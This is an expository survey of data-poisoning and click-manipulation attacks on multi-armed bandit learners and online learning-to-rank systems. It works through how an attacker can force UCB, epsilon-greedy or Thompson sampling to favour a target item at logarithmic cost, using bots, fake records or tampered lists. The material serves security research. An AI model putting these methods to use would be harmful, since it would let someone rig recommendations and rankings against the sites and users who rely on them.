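# Data poisoning and click manipulation against stochastic bandits and online learning to rank

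## How bandits and ranking algorithms learn from feedback, and what an attacker can change

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns which is best only from the payoffs of the options it tries. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates must decide with each coin whether to stay with the machine that has paid best so far or try another. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient before anyone knows which treatment is better. Bandit algorithms are now also used to choose advertisements, page layouts and network routes. Online learning to rank is a closely related problem in which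 the algorithm orders a list of items, as a search engine does, and learns from users' clicks.

Both kinds of algorithm learn from data that outsiders produce, and some of those outsiders have a stake in the result. A publisher may want its own article at the top of the page, or an advertiser may want a rival's ad to look unpopular. Either can pursue that goal by tampering with the feedback, and small changes can be enough. Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can make two standard bandit algorithms choose a bad option almost always, while altering the rewards by a total amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

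### The stochastic bandit and its regret

A news site choosing which of ten articles to show at the top of its front page illustrates the stochastic bandit problem. Each article is an arm, so L = 10, and each visitor is one round, with T rounds in all. The site's algorithm, the learner, shows one article per round and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. It never observes whether that visitor would have clicked on any of the other nine. In this example, article 1 gets a click from 30% of the visitors who see it, article 10 from 10%, and each of the other eight from between 10% and 18%. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The problem is "stochastic" because each arm's rewards come from one fixed distribution, whatever the learner does.

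The usual yardstick is regret, the reward the learner can expect to lose by not choosing the best arm every time. Write Δ_i for the distance between arm i's mean reward and the best arm's, and N_i(T) for the number of times the learner pulls arm i in T rounds. Then

regret = sum over all arms i of Δ_i × E[N_i(T)].

Each time the site shows article 10, its regret therefore grows by 0.20 clicks. If it always showed that article, it would lose 200,000 clicks over a million visitors, and its regret would grow in proportion to T.

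Good algorithms keep regret within a constant times log T. Regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each arm, so each term must also stay within that bound. The learner can therefore pull each inferior arm only about log T times, and it spends all the remaining rounds on the best arm.

A learner cannot stop trying a worse arm after a fixed number of pulls, because the number it needs grows with log T. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a lower bound that shows this, which goes back to Lai and Robbins in 1985. Imagine a second world that differs from the first only in that article 10 is the best. A learner that shows article 10 too few times cannot tell the two worlds apart with enough confidence, so if it does well in the first world, it will do badly in the second. For 0/1 rewards, this means the learner must pull arm i at least about log T / kl(μ_i, μ_best) times, where μ_i is the arm's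 mean reward and kl, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily data separate two click rates. For rates of 0.10 and 0.30, the divergence is 0.116, so the learner must show article 10 about 119 times in a million rounds.

That figure is asymptotic and can mislead for near-ties. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) proves that the bound can be arbitrarily loose for the standard UCB algorithm (described below) once a gap shrinks to the order of sqrt(L log T / T) times the noise level. With ten articles and a million visitors, that gap is about half a percentage point, up to a constant factor.

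### How the learner chooses

The simplest widely used rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε_t the learner picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest observed average. If ε_t stayed at 0.1, the site would keep showing random articles to 100,000 of every million visitors, so ε_t has to shrink over time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a result of Auer and colleagues that regret grows like (L log T)/d² when ε_t = L/(d²t) and d is smaller than the distance from the best arm to the runner-up. In the example that distance is 0.12. With d = 0.1, the first thousand visitors all get a random article, as do about 6,900 of the remaining 999,000. The site doesn't know the distance beforehand, though, and performance drops quickly if d is a poor guess.

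UCB, for "upper confidence bound", needs no coin flips. It adds to each arm's average a bonus for being little tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. In the form that Jun and colleagues attack, arm i's index in round t is

average reward of arm i + 3σ × sqrt(log t / N_i(t−1)),

where log is the natural logarithm and σ bounds the noise in the rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, σ = 1/2 is enough, so the bonus is 1.5 × sqrt(log t / N_i).

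Suppose that after 9,999 visitors, article 1 has had 6,000 showings and an observed click rate of 0.30. Its bonus is 0.059, so its index is 0.359. Article 10 has had 300 showings and 30 clicks. Its observed click rate is only 0.10, but its bonus is 0.263, so its index is 0.363. If the other eight articles have lower indices, the algorithm shows visitor 10,000 article 10, even though its observed click rate is a third of article 1's. Six showings in a row without a click would lower article 10's index to 0.358, and the algorithm would then show article 1 again.

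The logarithm comes out of the same formula. Once the bonus of an inferior arm is less than half its distance from the best arm, the learner can pull it again only if one of the two averages has strayed unusually far from its true mean. In their proof Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that such accidents add no more than a constant number of pulls over the whole run. For article 10 the bonus falls below 0.10 after 225 × log T showings, which is about 3,100 in a million rounds and about 3,600 in ten million. (This is a ceiling, some 26 times the 119 of the lower bound; UCB in this form is cautious.)

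Thompson sampling explores by sampling from a probability distribution that the learner keeps over each arm's unknown click rate. In *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), each distribution starts as Beta(1,1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A click adds one to the first parameter and a non-click adds one to the second, so article 10's record of 30 clicks in 300 displays gives Beta(31, 271). Each round, the learner draws one random rate per arm from these distributions and shows the arm with the highest draw.

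*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses three arms to show how uncertainty affects the algorithm's choices. The learner has tried the first two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. Thompson sampling then picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively. The second and third arms have the same observed average of 0.4, but the third is still chosen because it has barely been tested. Thompson sampling's regret is essentially the same as UCB's.

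All of these rules are sensitive to early feedback. Deleting one click lowers an arm's average by 1/N_i, which is 10 percentage points for an article shown ten times and a third of a percentage point for one shown 300 times. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) start from this sensitivity in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. UCB and similar algorithms base most of their decisions on a few observations from the opening phase, and a small amount of bad data there can raise regret to the order of T.

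### Ranked lists and click models

In online learning to rank, the learner displays K of the L items in order and observes which positions get clicks. Regret is now the expected number of clicks on the best list minus the expected number on the displayed lists. Ranking also makes feedback harder to interpret, because a user who doesn't click an item may have disliked it or never looked at it. A click model resolves this ambiguity by giving the probability of a click at each position of a displayed list.

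To compare the main ones, suppose the site shows three articles, A, B and C, with attractiveness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Attractiveness is the chance that a user who looks at an item clicks on it.

The position-based model multiplies the chance that a user clicks an item they look at by the chance that they look at its position. If users look at the top, middle and bottom positions with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.3, they click A, B and C, listed in that order, with probabilities 0.50, 0.24 and 0.06, for an average of 0.80 clicks per visitor. Reversing the order lowers the average to 0.59. In this model, a user may click several items, and the chance of a click on an item doesn't depend on which items are above it.

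In the cascade model, the user reads from the top and stops at the first attractive item. The click probabilities for the list A, B, C are now 0.5 for A, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06 for C. The user clicks at most once, and the total probability of a click is 0.76 in any order, because it is one minus the chance that the user likes none of the three. The learner gets no information about items below the click, because the user never saw them.

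Which of them is right? Probably neither, for a whole population of users. Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, point out that an algorithm built for one model loses its guarantees when users follow another, and may settle on a worse list. They define a broader class that contains both models: the click probability is still attractiveness times examination, but examination may depend on the other items in the list. Lattimore, Kveton and colleagues (2018), in *TopRank*, drop the product as well. In their general stochastic click model the click probability is an unknown function of the whole displayed list and the position, subject to four conditions:

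- Users never click an item that is not on display.
- Ordering the items by attractiveness gives the most expected clicks.
- If item i is at least as attractive as item j and the two trade places, the position that i gives up loses clicks at least in the ratio of their attractiveness.
- A position draws the fewest clicks, for an item as attractive as the one that belongs there, when the whole list is in the ideal order.

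All four conditions can hold even when both the position-based model and the cascade model fail. For example, if half the visitors follow the position-based model above and half follow the cascade model, article B gets a click with probability 0.22 in the list A, B, C and 0.28 in the list C, B, A, because fewer cascade readers stop above it in the second list. The position-based model fails because B's click probability changes while its position stays the same. The cascade model fails because some visitors click more than once.

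### Success and cost

An attacker picks a target arm or item that the learner would ordinarily abandon. The target is article 10 in the example and the last arm, L, with mean reward μ_L, in the general notation. Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the learner pulls the target in T − o(T) rounds, in expectation or with high probability, while the total tampering, called the attack cost, is o(T). Here o(T) stands for anything that grows more slowly than T, so the target's share of the rounds tends to 100% and the average tampering per round tends to zero. Both log T and the square root of T qualify, though at a million rounds log T is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

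For ranked lists, "choosing the target" can mean two things. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count a round as a success for the attacker if the target appears anywhere in the list. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) require the target to be ranked first. The second goal is harder, and it fits the cascade model poorly because every ordering of the best K items earns the same reward in that model, so even a perfect learner has no reason to keep a particular item first.

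The unit of attack cost also varies. With real-valued rewards, it is the total size of the changes, so lowering a reward by 0.3 adds 0.3. With clicks, each change is all or nothing and adds 1. None of these measures reflects the money or effort an attack takes. A botnet's thousandth false click may cost almost nothing, while altering even one entry in a company's internal data stream may require a break-in.

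### What the attacker can touch

In most of the literature, the attacker controls the feedback. The learner chooses, the user responds, and the attacker alters the response before it reaches the learner. Jun and colleagues consider industrial systems in which one module selects the article, another matches the click to it and a third updates the algorithm, so an attacker can tamper with the data between modules. An attacker who can pose as a user doesn't need to break into the system. Lykouris and colleagues describe bots that run searches to bring up a competitor's ad and then don't click on it, which lowers its measured click rate. Altered clicks must also be believable. The cascade model allows at most one click per list, so two clicks would reveal the attack.

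An attacker can also tamper with the list the user sees rather than with the clicks. Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that malware in a browser extension could do this. The learner sends out one list, the user sees another, and the learner attributes the clicks to the items it chose. Because every click comes from a real person following the true click model, the tampering is hard to detect from the clicks alone. The size of the attack is the number of list entries replaced.

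A fake record is a fabricated pair of arm and reward that the attacker adds to the learner's data, leaving the genuine feedback unchanged. An attacker who alters rewards can only affect the arm the learner has just pulled, but a fake record can concern any arm at any time. A fake record also raises the count N_i, which an altered reward does not. For example, if article 10 has 30 clicks in 300 displays and the attacker adds 100 fake clicks, its average rises from 0.10 to 0.325, above article 1. Its UCB bonus shrinks from 0.263 to 0.228 because the article now appears to have been tested more. The attacker's effort is measured by the number of records added.

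Finally, many systems load old logs before they start learning. An attacker who can edit those logs acts before the first round, when a single record has the most influence, and does not need to be present afterwards. However, this attacker cannot react to what the learner does later.

### Who moves first

In the protocol of Jun and colleagues, the learner pulls an arm, the environment draws the reward, and the attacker sees both before deciding how to change the reward. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first sets a probability for each arm, and the environment draws a reward for every arm. The adversary sees the probabilities, the rewards and the full history, and can change any of the rewards before the learner draws its arm. The corruption budget C in this model is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, whether or not the learner pulls that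 arm.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple attack to show how much an adversary's power depends on whether it moves before or after the learner. The adversary wants article 1 to look worse than the runner-up. If it moves second, it lowers the reward only in rounds when the learner shows article 1. Those rounds become rare as the attack takes effect, so the total change to the rewards may be of order log T, or a power of T with exponent below one, depending on the algorithm. If the adversary moves first, it doesn't know when the learner will show article 1, so it has to lower that article's reward in all T rounds, for a total change of order T.

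The comparison assumes a learner that randomises. UCB does not, so an adversary that knows the algorithm and the history can compute its next choice and is at no disadvantage when moving first. More generally, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an adversary that sets the payoffs outright can make any deterministic learner suffer regret of at least T/2. Randomising makes the learner's choice harder to predict, but it doesn't help against an adversary that waits to see the choice. Robust algorithms exist for both orders of play, but randomisation, a standard tool for designing them, is no use when the adversary moves second. Wang, Zuo and colleagues find that, even when the learner knows the budget in advance, an adversary that moves second can inflict L times as much extra regret as one that moves first.

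Papers name the two adversaries differently. Wang, Zuo and colleagues call the one who moves before the learner "medium" and the one who moves after it "strong", while *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) calls them "weak" and "strong". The strong adversary is usually more realistic for recommendation and ranking, because a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding how to respond.

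## The first attack: lowering the rewards of every other arm

Jun and colleagues' 2018 attack makes every arm except the target look bad. After the learner chooses an arm, the attacker can change the reward by any amount. Jun and colleagues measure the attacker's effort by the size of each change. They assume that the noise in the rewards has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The learner and the attacker both know σ, but neither knows any arm's mean.

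This attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, which makes no sense for clicks, so the reward in the news site example is now the profit on each visit in cents, which can be any number. Article 1 earns 0.30 on average and article 10, the target, earns 0.10. Arm i's gap, g_i, is the amount by which its mean reward exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't, so article 1's gap is 0.20. This differs from Δ_i in the regret formula, which is the distance from the best arm's mean.

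### An attacker who knows the means

Suppose the attacker knows every mean. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts μ_i − μ_L + ε from the reward, for some small positive ε, or nothing if the arm's mean is already at least ε below the target's. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and use it as a baseline. With ε = 0.05, the attacker takes 0.25 off every reward from article 1 and leaves article 10's rewards unchanged. The rewards the learner receives then average 0.05 for article 1 and 0.10 for article 10, so the learner correctly solves an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm.

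The cost follows from the learner's own regret guarantee. A learner with logarithmic regret pulls each inferior arm only about log T times, and every arm except the target is now inferior. The target therefore gets all but about log T of the rounds, and the attacker pays at most

sum over non-target arms i of (g_i + ε) × C_i × log T,

where the constant C_i depends on the algorithm and on the altered means. A learner that gives up on bad arms quickly is cheap to attack.

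This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses its arms. A conference reviewer of the paper by Jun and colleagues asked whether the learner could defend itself by switching to another algorithm. If the attacker knows the means, switching to another algorithm with logarithmic regret does not protect the learner.

### Raising the target costs far more

Raising the target's rewards directly is a more obvious plan, but it fails the definition of success because the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to T. Adding 0.25 to each of article 10's rewards would also make it the best arm, and the learner would then show it in nearly every round. The attacker would have to alter the reward each time, so the changes would total about 250,000 over a million visits.

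If the attacker adds a lot at the beginning and then stops, later genuine rewards dilute the effect. The learner's average for article 10 is its genuine average plus the total amount added divided by N_L. To hold that average at 0.30 when the genuine average is 0.10, the total added has to be 0.20 × N_L, and N_L goes up with almost every visitor. Similarly, the total subtracted from article 1's rewards has to be at least 0.20 × N_1, but N_1 stays small when the attack succeeds.

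Jun and colleagues ran both versions of the attack against epsilon-greedy and UCB for 10,000 rounds. The two arms had normally distributed rewards with means 1 and 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker wanted the learner to choose the second arm. Lowering the first arm's rewards by 1.2 or raising the second arm's by 1.2 made the learner choose the second arm almost always. The total change to the rewards grew logarithmically with the number of rounds when the attacker lowered the first arm's rewards, but came close to 12,000 when it raised the second arm's, because it had to add 1.2 in almost every round.

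Ma, one of the paper's four authors, turns this into a general principle in the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control* (2021). The attacker leaves the reward unchanged, or nearly so, when the learner takes the target action, and changes the reward for any other action to make the target look better. Ma also applies the principle to reinforcement learning and to games between several learners.

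### Subtracting a constant

An attacker who doesn't know the means might subtract the same amount A from every non-target reward. This succeeds only if A exceeds the largest gap. With A = 0.15, article 1 still averages 0.15 after the attack, against the target's 0.10, so the learner keeps showing article 1 to nearly everyone. The attacker then subtracts 0.15 in almost every round and gains nothing. In the simulations with means of 1 and 0, subtracting 0.8 would also leave the first arm ahead by 0.2.

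The main problem with using a constant A is that an attacker who doesn't know the gaps can't be sure that even a very large A is large enough. A large constant also takes as much from an arm that is barely better than the target as from the best arm. Jun and colleagues bound the cost of a successful constant attack at order A × L × log T. For UCB, this bound probably overstates the cost of a large A, because lowering an arm's rewards further also makes the learner pull it less often.

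### Using the observed averages instead

The attacker sees every genuine reward, so it can estimate the means as the run goes on. What it needs is a measure of how wrong those estimates might be. Jun and colleagues use the confidence radius

β(N) = sqrt( (2σ²/N) × log(π² L N² / (3δ)) ),

where δ is the probability of failure that the attacker accepts. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of N rewards strays from its mean by η or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Nη²/(2σ²)). Give each arm and each count N its own share of the failure probability, 6δ/(π² L N²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... = π²/6, the shares add up to δ. Setting the Hoeffding bound equal to the share and solving for η gives β(N). With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every arm's genuine average stays within β of its true mean in every round at once.

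Against UCB, the attacker leaves the first L rounds alone, in which the learner tries each arm once. From then on, whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the arm's average, as the learner sees it, down to

(target's average) − 2β(N_L) − Δ_0

or lower. Here Δ_0 is the margin, a positive number the attacker chooses. If the arm's average is already low enough, the attacker does nothing.

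In a simple example, a site has only articles 1 and 10, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and Δ_0 = 0.1, and every genuine reward equals its mean. After showing each article once, UCB picks article 1 in round 3. The target has only one reward so far, so β(1) = 0.312 and the ceiling on article 1's average reward is 0.10 − 0.625 − 0.10 = −0.625. Article 1's two rewards can therefore total at most −1.25. Their genuine sum is 0.60, so the attacker subtracts 1.85 from the round 3 reward, and the learner records a profit of −1.55 for that visit.

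The factor of 2 in front of β allows for error in the attacker's estimate of the target's mean reward. The target's average may be up to β above the true mean when the attacker sets the ceiling, and may later fall up to β below it. Even if both happen, the target's average stays at least Δ_0 above arm i's until the learner next pulls arm i, because β shrinks as the target collects more pulls.

### From the UCB rule to a limit on pulls

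That lasting margin is all the attacker needs to limit how often UCB returns to arm i. Suppose the learner pulls arm i in round t, having last pulled it at some earlier time after the attack began. Let N_i and N_L be the counts just before round t. UCB picks the highest index, so arm i's index must be at least the target's:

average of i + 3σ sqrt(log t / N_i) ≥ average of L + 3σ sqrt(log t / N_L).

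Move the averages to one side and the bonuses to the other:

3σ sqrt(log t / N_i) − 3σ sqrt(log t / N_L) ≥ average of L − average of i ≥ Δ_0.

Since the left side is positive, N_i is smaller than N_L, so no other arm overtakes the target in pulls. Dropping the target's bonus only makes the left side larger, which leaves

3σ sqrt(log t / N_i) > Δ_0, or N_i < (9σ²/Δ_0²) × log t.

The pull in round t adds one to N_i. Jun and colleagues state the limit as 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log T pulls, which also covers arms that the learner has tried only once or twice. Over the whole run, UCB pulls the target in at least

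T − (L − 1) × (2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log T)

rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. For σ = Δ_0 = 0.1 and T = 10 million, the limit is about 147 pulls per non-target arm. Doubling the margin to 0.2 brings it down to about 38.

This limit does not depend on the gaps. An arm far better than the target gets no more pulls than one slightly better, but the attacker must lower its reward by more on each pull.

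### What the attack costs

The total subtracted from arm i is N_i times the distance between its genuine average and the ceiling. The genuine average is at most μ_i + β(N_i), and the target's average is at least μ_L − β(N_L). Because arm i has no more pulls than the target, β(N_L) is no larger than β(N_i), and the total comes to at most

N_i × (g_i + Δ_0 + 4β(N_i)).

Writing M for the limit 2 + (9σ²/Δ_0²) log T and summing over the non-target arms, Jun and colleagues get a total attack cost of at most

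M × sum of (g_i + Δ_0) + σ(L − 1) × sqrt( 32 M log(π² L M² / (3δ)) ).

The first term covers the gaps and the margin, and the second allows for noise. In the two-article example with ten million visitors, they come to about 44 and 26. By comparison, raising article 10's reward by just its gap of 0.20 on every visit would require total reward changes of about two million.

With a margin on the order of σ, the attack cost grows like log T times (the sum of the gaps + σL). If the attacker knows T in advance, it can choose a wider margin and lower the cost to the order of the square root of log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) shows that this is close to the lowest possible cost.

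### Why the attacker pays early

In the two-article example, the first change of 1.85 keeps the learner from showing article 1 again until about round 130,000. The article's average is 0.725 below the target's, and after two pulls its bonus takes that long to make up the difference. The learner then shows it about ninety times in quick succession. The first four of those showings need no change, because the earlier −1.55 still holds the average down. After that, each needs a change of about 0.30, the gap plus the margin. The changes total about 28 by the end of this burst, and the remaining 9.87 million rounds add only about 15.

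With a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first change rises to 2.65 and leaves article 1's average 1.12 below the target's. An article shown twice has a bonus of only 0.85 in round 10 million, so the learner doesn't show article 1 again during the run. The attacker's changes total 2.65, compared with about 43 for the narrower margin.

The UCB simulations by Jun and colleagues followed this pattern. They used two arms with normal rewards, δ = 0.05 and ten million rounds, repeated 100 times. With σ fixed at 0.1, the attacker changed the rewards by a smaller total amount as the margin grew. A second set of runs fixed the margin at 0.1 and varied σ. In both sets, the total change rose sharply near the beginning and then slowly, roughly in line with log t. In the run for which they report pull counts, the learner chose the target in all but two of the ten million rounds. Without the attack, it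 chose the target 156 times.

### Attacking epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so the attacker doesn't need the margin. The attacker keeps each non-target arm's average reward at or below the target's average minus 2β(N_L), so the learner picks the target whenever it chooses the arm with the highest average. Jun and colleagues assume for convenience that the learner pulls the target first.

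The attacker has no influence over the rounds in which the learner picks at random, and those rounds determine the cost. If the exploration probability is cL/t for some constant c, the learner pulls each non-target arm roughly c log T times. The cost is then of order

(sum of gaps) × log T + σL × sqrt(log T),

ignoring factors of log log T. The noise term is smaller than for UCB with a margin near σ, because a fixed margin costs the same on every pull, whereas β shrinks. The attacker doesn't need to know the exploration schedule to carry this out.

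The attack's success does depend on the exploration schedule, though. If a site with ten articles kept choosing at random for 10% of its visitors, the nine other articles would always get 9% of visits, and the target's share would level off at 91%. The attacker would have to keep lowering the other articles' rewards, and the total reduction would grow in proportion to T. Constant exploration is still a poor defence, because it gives a fixed share of visits to inferior articles even when nobody attacks the site.

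Jun and colleagues again simulated two arms with normally distributed rewards, using exploration probability 1/t, δ = 0.025 and 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds. With σ at 0.1, the attacker's total reduction in rewards grew in proportion to log t, and faster for larger gaps. With the gap fixed at 1, noisier rewards required a larger total reduction, but the effect of noise faded over the run, as the formula predicts. When the gap and σ were both 0.1, the learner pulled the target 9,994 times in the first 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 times without the attack. Random exploration and the first arm's opening pull account for about five of the six rounds in which the attacked learner did not pull the target.

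### Rewards without a floor

All of this assumes that the attacker can lower a single reward without limit. In the example with a margin of 0.5, the learner records −2.35 for a visit to an article whose rewards normally average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is more than 26 standard deviations below the mean. The wide margin keeps the sum of the changes small, but it concentrates nearly all the tampering in one extreme value. Ma points out that an outlier detector can easily catch such a change.

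The same conference reviewer asked why an attacker should be able to change rewards arbitrarily, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. If the only possible rewards are click and no click, no arm's average can fall below zero, but the attack may need to keep the other arms' averages under a ceiling that is below zero. Limits on the attacker can also make it necessary to raise the target's rewards. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only add fake records before a UCB learner starts, with every fake reward inside the valid range. If the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the most efficient attacks must use a substantial share of those records to raise the target's average.

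## The least an attack can cost, and attacks that do not know the algorithm

In the two-article example, widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the attacker's total cost from about 43 to 2.65. Jun and colleagues left open how low the cost can go. Shiliang Zuo (2020; not the Zuo of the 2023 ranking paper) determined how the minimum cost grows with T for three standard learners in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*. It is on the order of sqrt(log T) for UCB and Thompson sampling, ignoring factors of log log T, and log T for epsilon-greedy.

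### Why one large change is the cheapest

Suppose UCB pulls a non-target arm i exactly n times in the whole run. For the target to stay ahead, arm i's average plus its bonus, 3σ sqrt(log T / n), must stay below the target's average. (The target's own bonus is negligible after so many pulls.) The attacker therefore has to lower arm i's average by g_i + 3σ sqrt(log T / n). Lowering an average of n rewards by that amount takes n times as much in total, which comes to

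n × g_i + 3σ × sqrt(n × log T).

Both terms grow with n, so the total change the attacker makes to the rewards is smallest when n = 1. With ten million visitors, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.20, the attack takes a change of 1.40 to a single reward. Spreading it over 100 showings of article 1 reduces each change to 0.32 but raises the total to about 32.

This argument comes from *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, the preprint version of the same paper. An attacker who knows T can use it directly. When the learner first tries each arm, the attacker lowers the reward so much that even the bonus at round T cannot make up the difference, and then does nothing for the rest of the run.

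### When the attacker does not know T

An attacker who doesn't know T can't be sure that any single change will last. A fixed margin avoids the problem, but then UCB keeps coming back, on the order of log t times. Zuo's solution is a margin that grows exponentially with the number of pulls. At the nth pull of arm i, the attacker lowers the arm's average to

(target's average) − 2β(N_L) − 3σ × e^n

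or below. The learner returns to the arm only when the bonus outgrows the margin, and because the bonus depends on the square root of a logarithm, this takes extremely long. Zuo proves that arm i gets at most ½ log log t pulls, rounded up. At ten million rounds the limit is two, and a third pull cannot happen before about round 5 × 10²³. The total cost is of order

σL × sqrt(log T) + sum of gaps,

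again ignoring factors of log log T, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the bound for a margin near σ, log T multiplied the gaps as well.

For the two-article site, suppose the learner shows article 10 first and every genuine reward equals its mean. When the learner first shows article 1, the attacker subtracts 1.64 from the reward, which leaves the article's average at −1.34. UCB does not show article 1 again until about round ten billion. The earlier wide-margin attack needed a larger change, 2.65, because it had to lower an average of two rewards instead of acting on the first.

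Zuo compared the two attacks on UCB over a million rounds, with two arms and normally distributed rewards. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 1, the new attack cost 2.4 and the old one 129.4. With σ = 2 and the same gap, the costs were 30.7 and 367.6. UCB never pulled the better arm more than twice under the new attack. The old attack's costs are about what a margin equal to σ would produce, and an attacker who knows T could make them much lower by widening the margin. The new attack's main advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know T. The tampering is as conspicuous as before, since subtracting 1.64 from one visit's profit moves it by more than 16 standard deviations.

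The same exponential margin works against Thompson sampling. Zuo considers a version in which the learner draws from a normal distribution centred on each arm's average, with standard deviation 1/sqrt(N_i). The Beta version described earlier accepts only rewards of 0 and 1. The margin now has to overcome the random draws instead of an exploration bonus. The spread of the draws does not depend on σ, so σ no longer multiplies sqrt(log T) in the cost. In the simulations with a gap of 1, the attack accordingly cost more against Thompson sampling than against UCB at σ = 0.1 (13.9 versus 2.4), but less at σ = 2 (25.0 versus 30.7).

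### Why the attacker cannot do better

Zuo proves the lower bounds for two arms with normally distributed rewards, where arm 1's mean reward exceeds the target's by g. The attacker is allowed to know T and to raise the target's rewards as well as lower arm 1's. Zuo says the results extend to more than two arms.

For UCB, suppose the attack works, so that arm 1 gets no more than T/26 pulls.

1. Take the last round in which UCB pulls the target. It lies in the second half of the run, and the target's index in that round is higher than arm 1's.
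2. The target has at least 25 times as many pulls as arm 1, so its bonus is at most a fifth of arm 1's. Its observed average must make up the rest.
3. Without tampering, arm 1's average would be higher by g, give or take noise. The attacker must have reversed this lead and also covered most of arm 1's bonus.
4. Moving an average of N_1 rewards that far takes at least N_1 × g plus a constant times σ sqrt(N_1 log T). Arm 1 has at least one pull, so the total is at least of order g + σ sqrt(log T).

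Zuo states that an attacker who changes the rewards by a total of less than g + 0.22σ sqrt(log T − 1) fails with probability 0.9. The constant 0.22 comes from an arithmetic error. The proof should subtract a fifth of the bonus 3σ sqrt(log t / N_1), which is 0.6σ sqrt(log t / N_1), but it subtracts only 0.2σ sqrt(log t / N_1). The bound still grows as sqrt(log T), because the inequality holds again if arm 1's share of the pulls is smaller than 1/26, as in the preprint's argument. In any case, the bound is about growth. For the two-article site with ten million visitors, the formula gives only about 0.29, a fifth of the 1.40 by which the attack changes its single altered reward.

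Thompson sampling can recover from an attack that changes rewards by at most g + 0.1 sqrt(log T) in total. Even if the whole change falls on arm 1's only reward so far, that arm's average ends up only 0.1 sqrt(log T) below the target's. The learner's random draws still favor arm 1 often enough that it pulls the arm at least T^0.8 times between rounds T/5 and T/2. With that many rewards, the tampering hardly changes the arm's average. From then on the learner picks arm 1 with probability above 0.4 in each round, and with probability about 0.8 it pulls arm 1 more than T/10 times in all.

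Epsilon-greedy takes more tampering to attack because the attacker can't keep the number of pulls of arm 1 down. If the learner picks each arm at random with probability c/t, arm 1 gets at least ½c log T random pulls, with high probability, however bad it looks. For the learner to prefer the target after those pulls, the target's average must be higher, so the tampering must have cancelled the gap over all of them. Allowing for noise, Zuo derives a minimum of c × g × log T / 6 for the total tampering. An attacker who uses less fails with probability 0.8, and arm 1 gets more than a quarter of the rounds.

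With c = 1 and ten million visitors, epsilon-greedy shows article 1 about 16 times at random, so the attacker has to subtract about 16 × 0.20 = 3.2 in total, whether in one large early change or in sixteen parts. That is only about twice the total needed against UCB, since at this horizon log T is 16 and its square root is 4.

The preprint suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as epsilon-greedy. The later result for Thompson sampling shows that randomness alone does not raise the order of the attack cost. Epsilon-greedy explores without using the observed averages, but Thompson sampling's random choices depend on those averages, which the attacker can manipulate.

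The preprint already contained lower bounds for UCB and epsilon-greedy, so any later claim that no lower bound on the attack cost was known is wrong. The UCB bound also applies to rewards of 0 and 1, because it assumes only that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. But the bound may be far too low for these rewards, since an attacker can change each click by at most 1.

### Estimating the gaps against an unknown learner

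All of these attacks use the learner's selection rule to set the margin. An attacker outside the company may not know which algorithm the site runs. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, adapt the oracle attack to this situation by replacing the true gaps with cautious estimates. (They also study an attacker who edits stored data between updates.) Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

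(genuine average of i) − (genuine average of the target) + β(N_i) + β(N_L),

or nothing if this is negative. With probability at least 1 − δ, the amount is never smaller than the true gap. In the two-article example, the attacker takes 0.825 off article 1's first reward. By the hundredth showing, if article 10 has had a million, it takes off only about 0.254.

Liu and Shroff state that this attack succeeds against any learner with logarithmic regret, at a cost of order

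sum over non-target arms of (g_i + 4β(1)) × log T.

The attacker needs to know σ, but not the arms' mean rewards or which bandit algorithm is running. The paper describes this as the first negative result showing that no good bandit algorithm can withstand an online attack.

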